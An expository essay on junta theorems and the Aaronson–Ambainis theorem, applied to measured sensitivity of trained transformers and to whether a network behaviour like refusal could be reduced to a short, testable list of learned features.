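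The polynomials that come closest to avoiding this are the Chebyshev polynomials, C_k(s) = cos(k·arccos s). They stay within [−1, 1] when s does, but for odd k their slope at 0 is k or −k. Dinur and colleagues use them to show that the theorem is nearly tight. Let u be the sum of the bits divided by √n, and let f be C_k(u/(10k)), replaced by 0 wherever that value falls outside [−1, 1]. For typical inputs, u is small and f is roughly ±u/10, so f has a fixed amount of weight spread evenly over single variables and is far from every small junta. The replacement matters only if |u| exceeds 10k, so the tail beyond k is at most e^(−ck²) for some constant c > 0.

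At k = 10, ignoring constants, Bourgain's threshold 1/√k is about 0.3, while the threshold e^(−k²) is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. A condition that strict is hard to verify by sampling, but a polynomial of degree k satisfies it automatically because its tail above degree k is zero.

### The Aaronson–Ambainis theorem

A bounded function of degree d is thus close to a junta on 2^(O(d))/ε² variables. The address function shows that the exponential dependence on d is unavoidable, but its address bits have large influence. In 2009 Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that every bounded function of degree d has a variable whose L2 influence is at least polynomial in Var(f)/d.

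The case d = 1 is easy. If f is a constant plus Σ aᵢxᵢ and stays between −1 and 1, then Σ |aᵢ| ≤ 1. The variance Σ aᵢ² is therefore at most the largest |aᵢ|, so some variable has influence aᵢ² ≥ Var(f)². The average of n bits attains this bound, since its variance is 1/n and each influence is 1/n².

For two-valued functions of any degree, the conjecture followed from known results. Ryan O'Donnell, Michael Saks, Oded Schramm and Rocco Servedio had shown that if a decision tree computes f by reading at most D variables on each input, then some variable has influence at least Var(f)/D. Every two-valued function of degree d has such a tree with D polynomial in d. For bounded functions in general, all known lower bounds on the largest influence fell exponentially in d.

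Turturean (2026), in *A Proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture*, proved that every function f from {−1,1}ⁿ to [−1,1] of degree at most d ≥ 1 has a variable with L2 influence at least

c·Var(f)^(5/2)/d⁶, where c = √15/(500π⁴) ≈ 7.95 × 10⁻⁵.

Better estimates for two intermediate quantities multiply the constant by 8. For functions of variance 1/4, the table compares the theorem with an earlier bound of Defant, Mastyło and Pérez, Var(f)²/(d⁴·e^(4d)).

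| Degree d | Earlier bound on the largest influence | Turturean's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 5 | 2.1 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10 | 2.7 × 10⁻²³ | 2.5 × 10⁻¹² |
| 20 | 7 × 10⁻⁴² | 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

These guarantees are still very small. By the Poincaré inequality, which also holds for L2 influence, some variable has influence at least Var(f)/n. At degree 10 and variance 1/4, this bound is stronger for any function of fewer than about 10¹¹ variables. Turturean leaves the best exponents open. The average of n bits shows that the exponent of the variance must be at least 2, and majority shows that the guarantee must depend on the degree.

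David Turturean found the proof with an AI research system, built at the company Physical Superintelligence (PSI), that ran many instances of an unreleased Anthropic model. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the system had a complete proof on the third day of the run. The proof assistant Lean checked it, and the system then improved the bound twice.

### How the proof works

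*Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter exposition with weaker exponents. The proof doesn't use hypercontractivity and starts from a way of assigning weights to variables.

1. At each input x, give every variable a nonnegative price. The prices form a **fractional certificate** if, for every input y, the variables on which x and y differ have a total price of at least |f(x) − f(y)|. The cost of the certificate is the sum of all n prices. For the average of n bits, a price of 2/n for each variable works, at a cost of 2. Agarwal and Ben-David had shown that a bounded function of degree d has a fractional certificate of cost O(d²) at every input. The rest of the proof does not use the degree.

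2. Turn f into a yes/no function f_t, which is 1 if f(x) > t and 0 otherwise. If x and y lie on opposite sides of t, then |f(x) − f(y)| is at least |f(x) − t|. Dividing the prices at x by |f(x) − t| therefore gives a fractional certificate for f_t. It is very expensive where f(x) is close to t, so a bound that depends on the highest cost would be useless.

3. The central result, the certificate-influence inequality, uses an average instead. For every non-constant function g with outputs 0 and 1, the largest influence is at least 4·A₁·A₀. Here A₁ is the average over all inputs of 1/cost where g = 1, counting 0 elsewhere, and A₀ is the same average for g = 0. Expensive inputs simply contribute little. For a single variable with price 1, the bound is 4·½·½ = 1, which is exact.

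4. To prove the inequality, take an input x with g(x) = 1 and an input y with g(y) = 0. Multiply each variable's price at x by its price at y, and let r be the sum of these products over the variables on which x and y differ. Let T contain those of them whose price at y is above r. Their total price at x is below 1, so flipping any of them at x leaves g equal to 1. A "routing lemma" then supplies an input z with g(z) = 1 that can differ from y only in variables on which x and y differ and which are outside T. Since g(z) and g(y) differ, these variables must have a total price of at least 1 at y. Each costs at most r, so z and y differ in at least 1/r variables. But the lemma also ensures that, for random x and y, the probability of having such a pair with z and y different in variable i is at most Inf_i/4. Low values of r therefore force the influences to be large. A weighted version of this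 argument, with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, gives step 3.

5. The routing lemma comes from a determinant. Suppose first that x and y are opposite corners of the cube. Form a matrix with a row and a column for each input where g = 1, and let the entry for x and z be the product of formal variables ζᵢ over all i where x and z agree. Each term of the determinant corresponds to a permutation of these inputs, and the exponent of ζᵢ counts how often the permutation fails to flip xᵢ. Row operations remove the permutations that fail to flip some variable in T without changing the terms of lowest order. Some permutation therefore flips everything in T and still rarely fails to flip any given variable. Any other pair x, y consists of opposite corners of a smaller cube, so averaging over smaller cubes gives the general lemma.

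We still have to relate the influence of xᵢ on f_t to its influence on f. Blanc and colleagues choose t at random near the average of f. Flipping xᵢ can carry f across t only if f(x) is within a small distance θ of t or the flip changes f by more than θ. The first is unlikely for a random t, and the second has probability at most of order 1/θ² times the L2 influence of xᵢ. With the best θ, this shows that some variable has influence at least a constant times Var(f)⁸/d¹². Turturean obtains better exponents by combining the inequalities for all thresholds.

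The tribes function shows why step 3 must count the weights on both sides. When tribes is on, the variables of one complete group form a certificate of total weight w. If this were enough to guarantee an influential variable, the largest influence would be at least polynomial in 1/w, but it is about 2^(−w). When tribes is off, turning on the missing variables of any group changes the output, so each group needs a weight of at least 1. The total weight is then at least the number of groups, about 0.69·2^w. Shachar Lovett and Jiapeng Zhang proposed in 2023 to prove the conjecture through an inequality that needs only one of the two sides, but tribes is a counterexample to that inequality.

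Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder (2026), in *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework*, gave another proof four days after Turturean's announcement. They extend a yes/no function defined on only part of the cube to the whole cube while keeping its total influence low. They then apply a special case of the certificate-influence inequality, for which they give a self-contained proof. Their bound on the largest influence is of order Var(f)¹²/d¹².

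### A list for each input

The theorem gives a simple procedure for estimating f(x) without reading all of x. The procedure reads the most influential variable and fixes it at its value. The remaining function is still bounded and has degree at most d, so if its variance is not small, it also has an influential variable. The procedure reads that variable next and repeats until the variance is small, then outputs the average of the remaining function.

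Total influence limits how many variables we read. At the start, the total L2 influence is at most d. Reading a variable lowers the total influence of the remaining function by that variable's influence, on average over its two values. If every variable we read has influence at least η, we therefore read at most d/η variables on average. For any fixed accuracy, this bound is polynomial in d and does not depend on n.

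For example, suppose p is a probability given by a polynomial of degree 10 in the inputs, and we want to know it to within 0.1 on 90% of inputs. It is enough to keep reading variables until the variance of p is at most 0.0005. Until then, f = 2p − 1 has variance above 0.002, so by Turturean's theorem some variable has influence at least 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁷. The average number of variables read is therefore at most 7 × 10¹⁷. A limit of 1.4 × 10¹⁹ is enough, allowing for inputs that need more reads than average. Turturean's simplified formula, (2d)⁸/(ε¹⁴δ⁸) for error ε on all but a fraction δ of inputs, gives 2.6 × 10³².

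No existing network has that many inputs, so the theorem is consistent with the procedure reading every input. The bound may be very loose. At degree 1, the same calculation gives 1.4 × 10¹² variables, while the exact bound for linear functions, Var(f)², gives 5 million.

Even if the true number were small, the procedure would not produce one short list of variables for all inputs, because the variable it reads next depends on the values it has already seen. For the address function with 20 address bits, it reads 21 variables on any one input but uses all 1,048,596 across all inputs. In general, a procedure that reads q bits on each input can use up to 2^q − 1 different variables. The theorem of Dinur and colleagues gives one list for all inputs, but the list can be exponentially long in d.

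Noise-averaged majority doesn't even have a short list for each input, because every variable has an L2 influence of about 0.16/n. This does not contradict the Aaronson–Ambainis theorem, which applies to bounded polynomials of low degree. Cutting the function's expansion at a fixed degree gives a polynomial that is close to it on average but takes values of order √n or more on rare inputs. Suppose instead that a polynomial of degree d stays between −1 and 1 and has a small mean squared error. Averaging it over all orderings of the variables makes its influences equal without increasing the error. Each influence is then at most d/n, but the theorem requires at least a constant over d⁶, so d must be at least of order n^(1/7). The theorem therefore does not extend to functions that have an exponentially small Fourier tail but not low degree.

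Aaronson and Ambainis wanted this procedure for simulating quantum computers. If a quantum algorithm reads its input T times, its probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in the input bits. The procedure therefore lets an ordinary computer estimate that probability on most inputs with polynomially many readings. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, stresses that this does not rule out quantum speedups in general. Shor's factoring algorithm, for example, relies on a repeating pattern that almost no random input has. The result covers only yes/no questions. For search problems, Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry had already found an exponential quantum advantage on random inputs.

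The theorem also holds for some other input distributions. Girish, Mittal and colleagues (2026) had shown in *Distributional Variants of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture* that the conjecture for fair bits is equivalent to the conjecture for independent bits that equal 1 with any fixed probability p strictly between 0 and 1, and to its version on slices with a fixed proportion of ones. The equivalence requires p to stay away from 0 and 1 as n grows, so it does not cover p = 1/n, where each bit is rarely 1.

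## Do trained networks have low total influence?

Applying these theorems to a trained network requires measuring its total influence. Most studies instead report the average influence per input variable, which is the total divided by n. A low average can still give a high total, since an average of 0.01 per word over a 1,000-word prompt adds up to 10.

That total influence is far too high for Friedgut's theorem to give a useful bound. With 1,000 inputs and an allowed error of 25%, even the log-Sobolev version of the bound falls below 1,000 variables only if the total influence is below about 1.4. At 10% error, the bound is at least 110,000 variables for any balanced function, which is more than the number of inputs varied in any of the experiments below.

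### Redrawing the words of a text

In *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*, Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021) estimated the sensitivity of 15 language tasks. For most tasks, they used as labels the outputs of RoBERTa, a pretrained **transformer** (a network in which each position of the input takes in information from the others through weighted averages). For each chosen set of words, a second model, XLNet, generated ten replacements that fit the rest of the text. The sensitivity of the set is the variance of the label, on a scale from −1 to 1, over these replacements. The **block sensitivity** of a text is the largest sum of these variances over all ways of splitting the text into disjoint sets of words.

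For fair bits and sets of size one, the variance is 1 if flipping the bit changes the output and 0 otherwise, so the average sum is exactly the total influence, I. Hahn and colleagues tried single words as well as larger sets, and including larger sets can only raise the maximum. Apart from sampling error, the average block sensitivity is therefore at least the total for single words.

For simple text classification, such as deciding whether a review is positive, most texts had a block sensitivity below 3. The highest averages came from tasks that need more reasoning, such as deciding whether one text implies another. In text classification, sensitivity rose with length over very short texts and then levelled off, which is the bounded total influence that Friedgut's theorem assumes. In the harder tasks, it kept rising with length.

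But these sums are over dependent words. In "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", XLNet replaces "witty" with another positive adjective because the words around it are positive, so the label stays the same. Each adjective has almost no influence, just as a bit has no influence when another bit always equals it. Replacing the whole phrase does change the label, which is why Hahn and colleagues considered blocks.

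Bounded sensitivity also doesn't imply that a classifier depends on only a few words. Hahn and colleagues prove that if a classifier averages the vectors of the words in a text and applies a smooth function to the result, its block sensitivity is bounded by a constant that doesn't depend on the text's length. Such a classifier can weight every word equally. Its score then has small total L2 influence but is far from every small junta, like the noise-averaged majority.

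### Flipping bits

Experiments on random bit strings satisfy the theorems' assumptions, so their results convert exactly to total influence. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads its input one token at a time. They first gave both types of network random weights and measured the fraction of single-bit flips that changed the output, mostly on strings of 20 bits. For a random Boolean function of 20 bits, this fraction is near 1/2, which means a total influence near 10. With weights drawn from a wide range, transformers were usually far below this, and LSTMs were higher than transformers. With the smaller weights that people use to start training, both were low.

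By the Poincaré inequality, a Boolean function with total influence near zero is nearly constant, so finding one tells us little about juntas. Results from trained networks are more informative. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs to memorise random labels for 1,000 strings of 40 bits. Both reached zero training error, but the transformers were less sensitive on strings outside the training set.

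They also trained transformers and LSTMs on the parity of 4 bits out of 40. The transformers learned it even when up to 20% of the training labels were wrong, so their total influence was 4, the same as the target's. The LSTMs fitted the training data perfectly but did no better than chance on new strings. The LSTMs easily learned the parity of all 40 bits, while the transformers struggled with it.

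Low total influence does not guarantee that transformers will generalise well, though. Bhattamishra and colleagues could not get them to do so with 5 relevant bits out of 100. In *Trapped by simplicity* (2026), some of the input bits are wrong instead of the labels, and transformers learn some functions but not others. The paper attributes the failures to the same preference for low sensitivity.

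The difference between the two architectures may also be specific to artificial data. When Bhattamishra and colleagues replaced single words with random ones in two sets of film reviews, transformers did not tend to end up less sensitive than LSTMs.

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, measured how sensitivity varies across 100-bit strings. All their transformers trained on majority learned it perfectly, and the sensitivities clustered at 0 and about 50, as expected for majority. A trained transformer can therefore have only 8% of parity's total influence and still be far from every small junta.

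### Why parity is hard for a transformer

*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) explains the difficulty through the effect of small changes to a network's weights.

A transformer combines information from n positions by averaging. If the weights stay bounded, changing one input bit changes such an average by an amount of order 1/n. But parity switches between 1 and −1 whenever a single bit flips, however long the input is, so a network that computes parity has to magnify these small differences.

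**Layer normalisation** can do this. This step subtracts the mean from the vector at each position and divides by the standard deviation of its entries. If the entries are nearly equal, the divisor is close to zero and small differences become large. Let B be the product, over all layers, of one plus the largest such magnification. Hahn and Rofin prove that

C·E[B²] ≥ I/√(n·log n) − H/n,

where C depends on the size of the weights and H is the number of attention heads, the units that compute the averages. For parity, I = n, so the right side grows like √(n/log n). Either the weights or the magnification must grow with the length of the input. For majority, I is about 0.8√n and the right side stays bounded.

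Strong magnification is fragile because it needs vectors whose entries are almost exactly equal. A small random change to the weights usually makes the entries less equal, the divisor is no longer tiny, and most of the sensitivity disappears. The changed network computes a different function. For a network with ±1 outputs, Hahn and Rofin show that the average squared change in the output is at least about

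I/n,

minus a term that becomes very small as the vectors get longer. This holds for arbitrarily small changes to the weights if the input is long enough. For parity the bound is close to 1, which is the squared error of a network that outputs 0 on every input.

A network that computes parity is thus at a **sharp minimum** of the training error, where the error is low at one setting of the weights but high at almost all nearby settings. Neither random initialization nor training, which moves the weights in small steps, is likely to reach such a point.

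Hahn and Rofin tested this on strings of 4 to 30 bits. For parity, sharpness rose steadily with length. For majority and for a function that copies the first bit, it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. In 39 successful runs on 25-bit parity, the training error dropped just as sharpness jumped.

Other work supports the connection. In *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier with a penalty on sensitivity. Random changes to its weights then altered 40% of its predictions, compared with 53% without the penalty. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) argues that higher-degree functions need larger weights and give the training error higher curvature.

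But the explanation rules out much less than Friedgut's theorem requires. The bound on sharpness is I/n, which is small unless total influence grows in proportion to n. For example, majority on 1,000 inputs has a total influence of 25, so the bound is 0.025.

It also applies only to functions the network computes in one pass. If a transformer writes down the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on, each step depends only on the previous result and one new bit. Hahn and Rofin found that sharpness stayed low with such a scratchpad even for about 300 bits. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) describes the same effect for chain of thought, the intermediate text a language model writes before its answer. A model that reasons this way could give final answers with high total influence even though each step has low total influence.

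### Low sensitivity can favour a vote over a single input

A preference for low sensitivity can lead to functions of many variables, because a vote with a clear margin is less sensitive than a rule that relies on one input.

Vasudeva and colleagues built artificial texts in which two rules both predict the label. In one experiment, a single token reveals the label, and so does a majority vote of 17 other tokens, with 12 for the correct label and 5 against. Changing any one token cannot reverse a 12–5 vote, so the voting rule has sensitivity zero on these texts, while the single-token rule has an average sensitivity of 0.034 per token. A small transformer learned the voting rule. In another experiment, the texts contained three copies of the revealing token and the vote was 3–2. This made the voting rule the more sensitive one, and the transformer learned to use the revealing tokens.

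A theorem of Kövér and colleagues points the same way. Suppose a transformer has L layers and vectors of length D, and layer normalisation divides by the exact standard deviation. Then for almost every choice of weights, once the input length N is large enough, there are at least

N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5)

inputs on which no single flip changes the output. The network must also keep its score a fixed distance from the decision threshold.

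Parity has no inputs whose output stays the same whichever single bit is flipped. Neither does the function that copies the first bit, since flipping that bit always changes the output. The theorem therefore excludes the copying function for long enough inputs, although it is a 1-junta with total influence 1. The theorem does not exclude majority, which has exponentially many inputs where the margin is too wide for one flip to change the output. Kövér and colleagues conjecture that a positive fraction of weight settings compute majority.

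The limit is far from the lengths tested. At 100 bits, all the trained transformers copied the first bit correctly. So the theorem doesn't show that transformers avoid juntas in practice, but it does show that "low sensitivity" in this literature is a different property from dependence on few inputs.

### Noise on image patches and word embeddings

For real data, Vasudeva and colleagues add random noise to one patch of an image, or to the vector that represents one word fragment, and check whether the prediction changes. They average the results over patches or fragments and over the training data. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the average was 0.005 for a vision transformer and 0.367 for DenseNet-121, a convolutional network. For RoBERTa and an LSTM, both trained from scratch to recognise duplicate questions, the averages were 0.03 and 0.09.

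Multiplying by the number of inputs, n, gives a total. The table uses an assumed n of 64 patches for a CIFAR-10 image, 196 patches for an ImageNet photograph, 50 fragments for a pair of questions and 20 words for a text to classify. The last column gives the total influence below which the log-Sobolev version of Friedgut's bound is smaller than n at 25% error.

| Network and task | Change to one input | Inputs n | Total | Bound is below n only if I is under |
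|---|---|---|---|---|
| transformer, parity of 4 bits | flip | 40 | 4 | 0.84 |
| transformer, majority | flip | 100 | 8.0 | 0.99 |
| RoBERTa, text classification | redrawn word | 20 | mostly below 3 | 0.73 |
| RoBERTa, duplicate questions | noise | 50 | 1.5 | 0.87 |
| LSTM, duplicate questions | noise | 50 | 4.5 | 0.87 |
| small vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | noise | 64 | 0.32 | 0.91 |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | noise | 64 | 23.5 | 0.91 |
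| ViT/L-16 vision transformer, ImageNet | noise | 196 | 3.7 | 1.1 |
| ConvNext convolutional network, ImageNet | noise | 196 | 6.7 | 1.1 |

Only the small vision transformer is clearly under its limit, and its figure is not a total influence in the theorem's sense, because it was measured by adding noise to each patch instead of redrawing it. If the patches were independent and we redrew all 64 one after another, we would end with an unrelated image, which belongs to a different class 90% of the time. The probabilities of a change of class at each step would then add up to at least 0.9. The measured total is 0.32, so adding noise to a patch must be a much weaker change than redrawing it. Stronger noise would probably give a larger total.

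The noise experiments also disturb only one patch or fragment of a real image or text at a time, whereas total influence counts inputs with many changes too.

Even with a million inputs, the limit on total influence at 25% error is still only about 2.8. For the four-bit parity, the bound at that error allows about 280 million variables.

### Recovering interactions from masked prompts

Another approach is to look for the large Fourier coefficients directly. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) take one prompt and use each variable to mark whether a word or sentence is visible or masked. The function's value is a number, such as the model's score for "positive" or its probability of producing its original answer. A coefficient on several words measures their interaction. In "Her acting never fails to impress", for example, "never" and "fails" are negative separately but positive together.

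A prompt of 1,000 words has about 8 × 10¹² possible interactions among exactly five words, too many to test one by one. SPEX (Spectral Explainer) relies on the assumption that only a few are large.

1. It runs the model on 256 masks that form a random 8-dimensional slice of the cube. The Fourier transform of these outputs consists of 256 numbers, each of which is a sum of many coefficients of the full function.
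2. If only one coefficient in a sum is large, SPEX can identify its set of words. It changes all the masks by a fixed pattern, which reverses the coefficient's sign if the pattern and the set overlap in an odd number of words. Patterns from an error-correcting code reveal the set even when the outputs are noisy.
3. It subtracts the coefficients found so far, which may leave other sums with a single large coefficient, and repeats.

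With the paper's settings, which use three such slices, this takes about 38,000 model runs for 1,000 words. Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews with DistilBERT, a small transformer, and on questions about longer texts with Llama 3.2 3B. They report that interactions usually involve fewer than five inputs. On large inputs, SPEX reconstructed the model's outputs up to 20% better than methods that give each word a separate score.

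*ProxySPEX* (2025) cuts the number of runs by a factor of about ten. It uses the fact that when a large set of words interacts in a language model, smaller subsets of it usually do too.

These results come closer to giving a short list of relevant variables than any of the sensitivity measurements. A reconstruction that uses 40 interactions of at most five words each depends on at most 200 words, so it is already a junta, and its error can be measured on random masks without any theorem. But each prompt needs its own list because its words are different.

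The reconstructions do not show that total influence is low. Suppose a reconstruction explains 90% of the variance of the score for a 1,000-word prompt, using no interaction above order five. The other 10% could come from interactions among hundreds of words, and the total L2 influence could be as large as 104 times the variance. The reconstruction does limit the Fourier tail above order five to 10% of the variance, but for real-valued scores the theorem of Dinur and colleagues requires an exponentially small tail.

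### Inside the network

All of these figures concern the network's inputs, except those from one application of ProxySPEX that treats attention heads as the variables and finds interactions among them. None of the studies above changes learned features one at a time or gives the total influence of a behaviour such as refusing a request.

We could estimate a network's total influence by sampling. Each trial would change one random feature of a random input and record whether the behaviour changes. The estimate would be the fraction of trials in which it changes, multiplied by the number of features. With 10,000 features and a true total influence of 3, about 330,000 trials would give a standard error of 0.3. Since most features are rarely active, each trial should redraw the feature's value instead of flipping it.

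## Would a low-influence network behaviour reduce to a short list of features?

Suppose a network's refusal behaviour has a total influence of 3, measured over its learned features. Friedgut's theorem seems to imply that a limited number of those features determine almost every refusal, so a person could read them and know what the network refuses.

### Enumerative safety

The idea of checking a model against a list of its features goes back to Anthropic's early work on interpretability. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed listing all of a model's features as a way to be confident that it will never deliberately deceive or manipulate people. Researchers could then check claims about every feature, which might also reveal dangers that nobody had thought to look for. They expected the list to include features for deception, because a model that represents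 the world has to represent deception too. Researchers would therefore check that the features for deceptive behaviour take no part in certain **circuits**, which are groups of connected features that carry out a computation. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) calls this approach **enumerative safety**.

Olah (2023) calls the idea vague and highly speculative in *Interpretability Dreams*. Large language models have millions of neurons and probably many more features, which may be too many to understand unless they fall into families. A junta theorem suggests another approach, in which a person would have to examine only the features that matter for one behaviour.

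By 2025, researchers disagreed about whether to keep aiming for a complete account of a network's behaviour. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* that it had stopped pursuing complete reverse engineering, which still felt far out of reach, and would work on problems where partial understanding helps. Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the larger goal the same year in *An ambitious vision for interpretability*, but conceded that every existing method still scores zero on the strictest tests anyone has devised. One reader replied that no person can fully understand a network, because it inherits too much of the world's detail. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys both programmes and repeats Gao's judgement that current tools fall far short of the coverage a complete account needs.

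A short list for one behaviour is a more modest aim. The argument for it has six premises:

1. The features are complete, so their values determine what the network does.
2. Each feature is either on or off.
3. The features vary independently.
4. The behaviour is a yes/no matter.
5. Its total influence is small.
6. It is enough to predict the behaviour on all but a small fraction of inputs.

If the first five hold, and each feature is on about half the time, then by Friedgut's theorem a bounded number of features determine the behaviour up to a small error. The sixth is that this error is acceptable.

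### Do learned features satisfy the premises?

Researchers usually find features with a **sparse autoencoder**, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. A **transcoder** does the same for a layer's computation. Neither reproduces the network exactly, so *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) adds an error term to each transcoder, equal to whatever the transcoder missed. The patched network matches the original, but only on the one input that supplied the error terms. When *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) removed such error terms from the main stream of activations in Pythia-70M, a small language model, performance suffered badly.

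We could add the error terms to the list of variables, but nobody can interpret them. If we leave them out, the features no longer determine the output, and the best we can do is average over the missing part. This turns a yes/no behaviour into a number between −1 and 1. For such functions, a small total L2 influence does not guarantee a junta, and the noise-averaged majority vote is a counterexample.

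Using a network's own neurons as the units avoids the error terms, and Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend neurons partly for this reason in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. But the choice of units changes the total influence. Let x₁, …, x₁₀₀ be independent fair ±1 bits, and let yᵢ = x₁x₂⋯xᵢ. The y's are also independent fair ±1 bits, and either set of bits determines the other. The parity of the x's is y₁₀₀, so the same behaviour has total influence 100 as a function of the x's and 1 as a function of the y's.

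It would help to know which features the network uses. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a trained network's features are usually unknown and that every method only estimates them. It cites an experiment in which sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A good score is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's real features.

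The second premise fails for some features even in networks designed to be easy to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code with nearly all the weights forced to zero. In one of these networks, the strength of a single channel encodes how deeply a list is nested. For continuous inputs, the junta theorem holds only if the function is monotone, because one real number can encode a whole address.

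Even features that are only on or off would not behave like fair coins. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) describes transcoders in which about 360 features are active on each token. In a dictionary of ten million features, the average feature would then be on for 0.0036% of tokens. Suppose every feature is on that often and the total influence, counting flips, is 3. By the Poincaré inequality for redrawn variables, the rarer output then has probability at most about 0.011%, so the behaviour is almost constant and there is little to explain. If the total is 3 counting redraws instead, the behaviour could be an OR of a great many features, which has short certificates but can't be reduced to a short list of features.

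Learned features also do not vary independently. A sparse autoencoder may split one feature of the network into several, as Shi and colleagues report, and variables that copy one another can all have zero influence even though the output depends on them. Networks sometimes produce the same effect through self-repair, in which other parts of the network make up for a deleted part. The reader who replied to Gao mentions this. Low total influence can therefore be a sign of redundancy.

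Independence also conflicts with how networks store features. With ten million independent fair bits, a typical input has about five million features on at once. Elhage and colleagues cite a bound from compressed sensing that a layer needs at least on the order of k·log(n/k) dimensions to recover k active features out of n. Here that comes to millions of dimensions, while the layers of current language models have thousands. So almost all the inputs in the theorem's average correspond to no usable state of the network. The KKL theorem has versions for some kinds of dependent input, but they guarantee only that some variable is influential.

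The fourth premise is the easiest to satisfy. Gao and colleagues study 20 tasks in which the network chooses between two continuations. A grader can also sort answers into refusals and non-refusals. But many studies of features measure a score, such as the difference between two words' **logits**, the numbers that the network turns into probabilities. A small effect on the score can still reverse many decisions.

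No study has yet tested the fifth premise on learned features. The premise is also stronger than necessary, because Bourgain's theorem requires only a small Fourier tail in its place, though it still requires the independence premise.

Whether the last premise holds depends on what the list is for. Olah wants to support claims such as "a model will never lie", which concern the worst case and inputs unlike anything in training. The junta theorems bound the average error over one distribution. If a service answers 100 million requests a day, a list with an error of 0.1% can be wrong about 100,000 of them, and an attacker can search for those.

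### Ten million features

Suppose all six premises hold anyway. A network has ten million features, a behaviour has total influence 3, and we accept an error of 5%. Then I/ε is 60, and the first proof of Friedgut's theorem allows a junta of

I³·9^(I/ε) / (9ε²) = 27·9⁶⁰ / 0.0225 ≈ 2.2 × 10⁶⁰

features. The log-Sobolev version allows about 10²⁸. Both numbers are far above ten million, so the theorem gives no list.

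At this error, the log-Sobolev bound is below ten million only when the total influence is under about 0.72. A behaviour that occurs half the time has a total influence of at least 1. Harper's inequality implies that the total influence can be as low as 0.72 only if the rarer answer has probability below about 12%, so the bound can help only with fairly one-sided behaviours.

Even a better proof could not guarantee a short list in the example from the total influence alone, because some behaviours with total influence below 3 need a list of more than a million features. In one such behaviour, three features act as switches. When all three are on, 23 other features form an address that selects one of 8,388,608 data features, and the behaviour copies the selected one. Otherwise it copies one further feature. The total influence is 2.8. A list with 5% error can be wrong on up to 40% of the inputs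 where all the switches are on, but it must still include a fifth of the data features, or about 1.7 million.

### Testing a list directly

If somebody proposes a set J of features, we can easily test it without the theorem. We run the network on a random input and record whether the behaviour occurs. Then we keep the values of the features in J, redraw everything else, and see whether the behaviour changes. We write r for the probability of a change.

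Suppose first that we redraw the rest from its correct distribution given the values in J. Let m again be the average ±1 output given those values, so that the best guess from J is wrong with probability (1 − |m|)/2. The old and new outputs are then independent with average m, so they differ with probability (1 − m²)/2, which is between one and two times as large. Averaging over the values in J gives

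error of the best function of J ≤ r ≤ 2 × (error of the best function of J).

A change rate of 20%, for example, means that the best function of J is wrong on between 10% and 20% of inputs.

If the change rate is r, then N independent paired runs all show no change with probability (1 − r)^N. For N = 3,000, this drops below 5% once r exceeds 0.0998%. So if 3,000 paired runs show no change, we can be 95% confident that the error is below about 0.1%. If ten of the 3,000 runs show a change, the 95% limit on the error rises only to about 0.57%. Fifty-nine runs without a change are enough to establish an error below 5%, as in the example with ten million features.

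None of these numbers depends on how many features there are or on their total influence. But we have to choose J before running the test. If someone tries 1,000 lists on the same 3,000 runs and keeps one that shows no change, the limit rises from 0.1% to about 0.33%.

### When the features depend on one another

Redrawing the features outside J given those in J is difficult when the features are dependent, because nobody has a formula for their joint distribution. One solution is to compare the network's behaviour on pairs of real inputs that agree on J. If a pattern of values on J has probability q, finding a match takes 1/q draws on average. Averaged over patterns, weighted by their probability, the number of draws per pair equals the number of patterns that occur. If J contains 20 on/off features, this is at most about a million, and probably far fewer when most features are rarely on.

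A simpler solution is to take everything outside J from a second, unrelated input. The resulting hybrid may be unlike any natural input, but one side of the bound still holds. For a fixed second input, the output on the hybrid is a function of the values in J alone, and r is the average error of these functions over all choices of the second input. The best function of J therefore has error at most r, however strongly the features depend on one another.

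Of the six premises, this version of the test needs only that the behaviour is yes/no and that we accept rare errors. The dictionary may be incomplete, provided that J lies in one layer and every other activation at that depth, including error terms, comes from the second input. The features in J may have any strength, and the total influence may be large.

However, the change rate no longer gives a lower bound on the error. Suppose the behaviour is the majority of three bits that are always equal, and J contains only the first. That bit determines the output exactly. But when the other two bits come from an unrelated input, they outvote the first whenever they differ from it, so the output changes half the time. A low change rate therefore supports the list, but a high one may only reflect how the network behaves on hybrids that are unlike real inputs.

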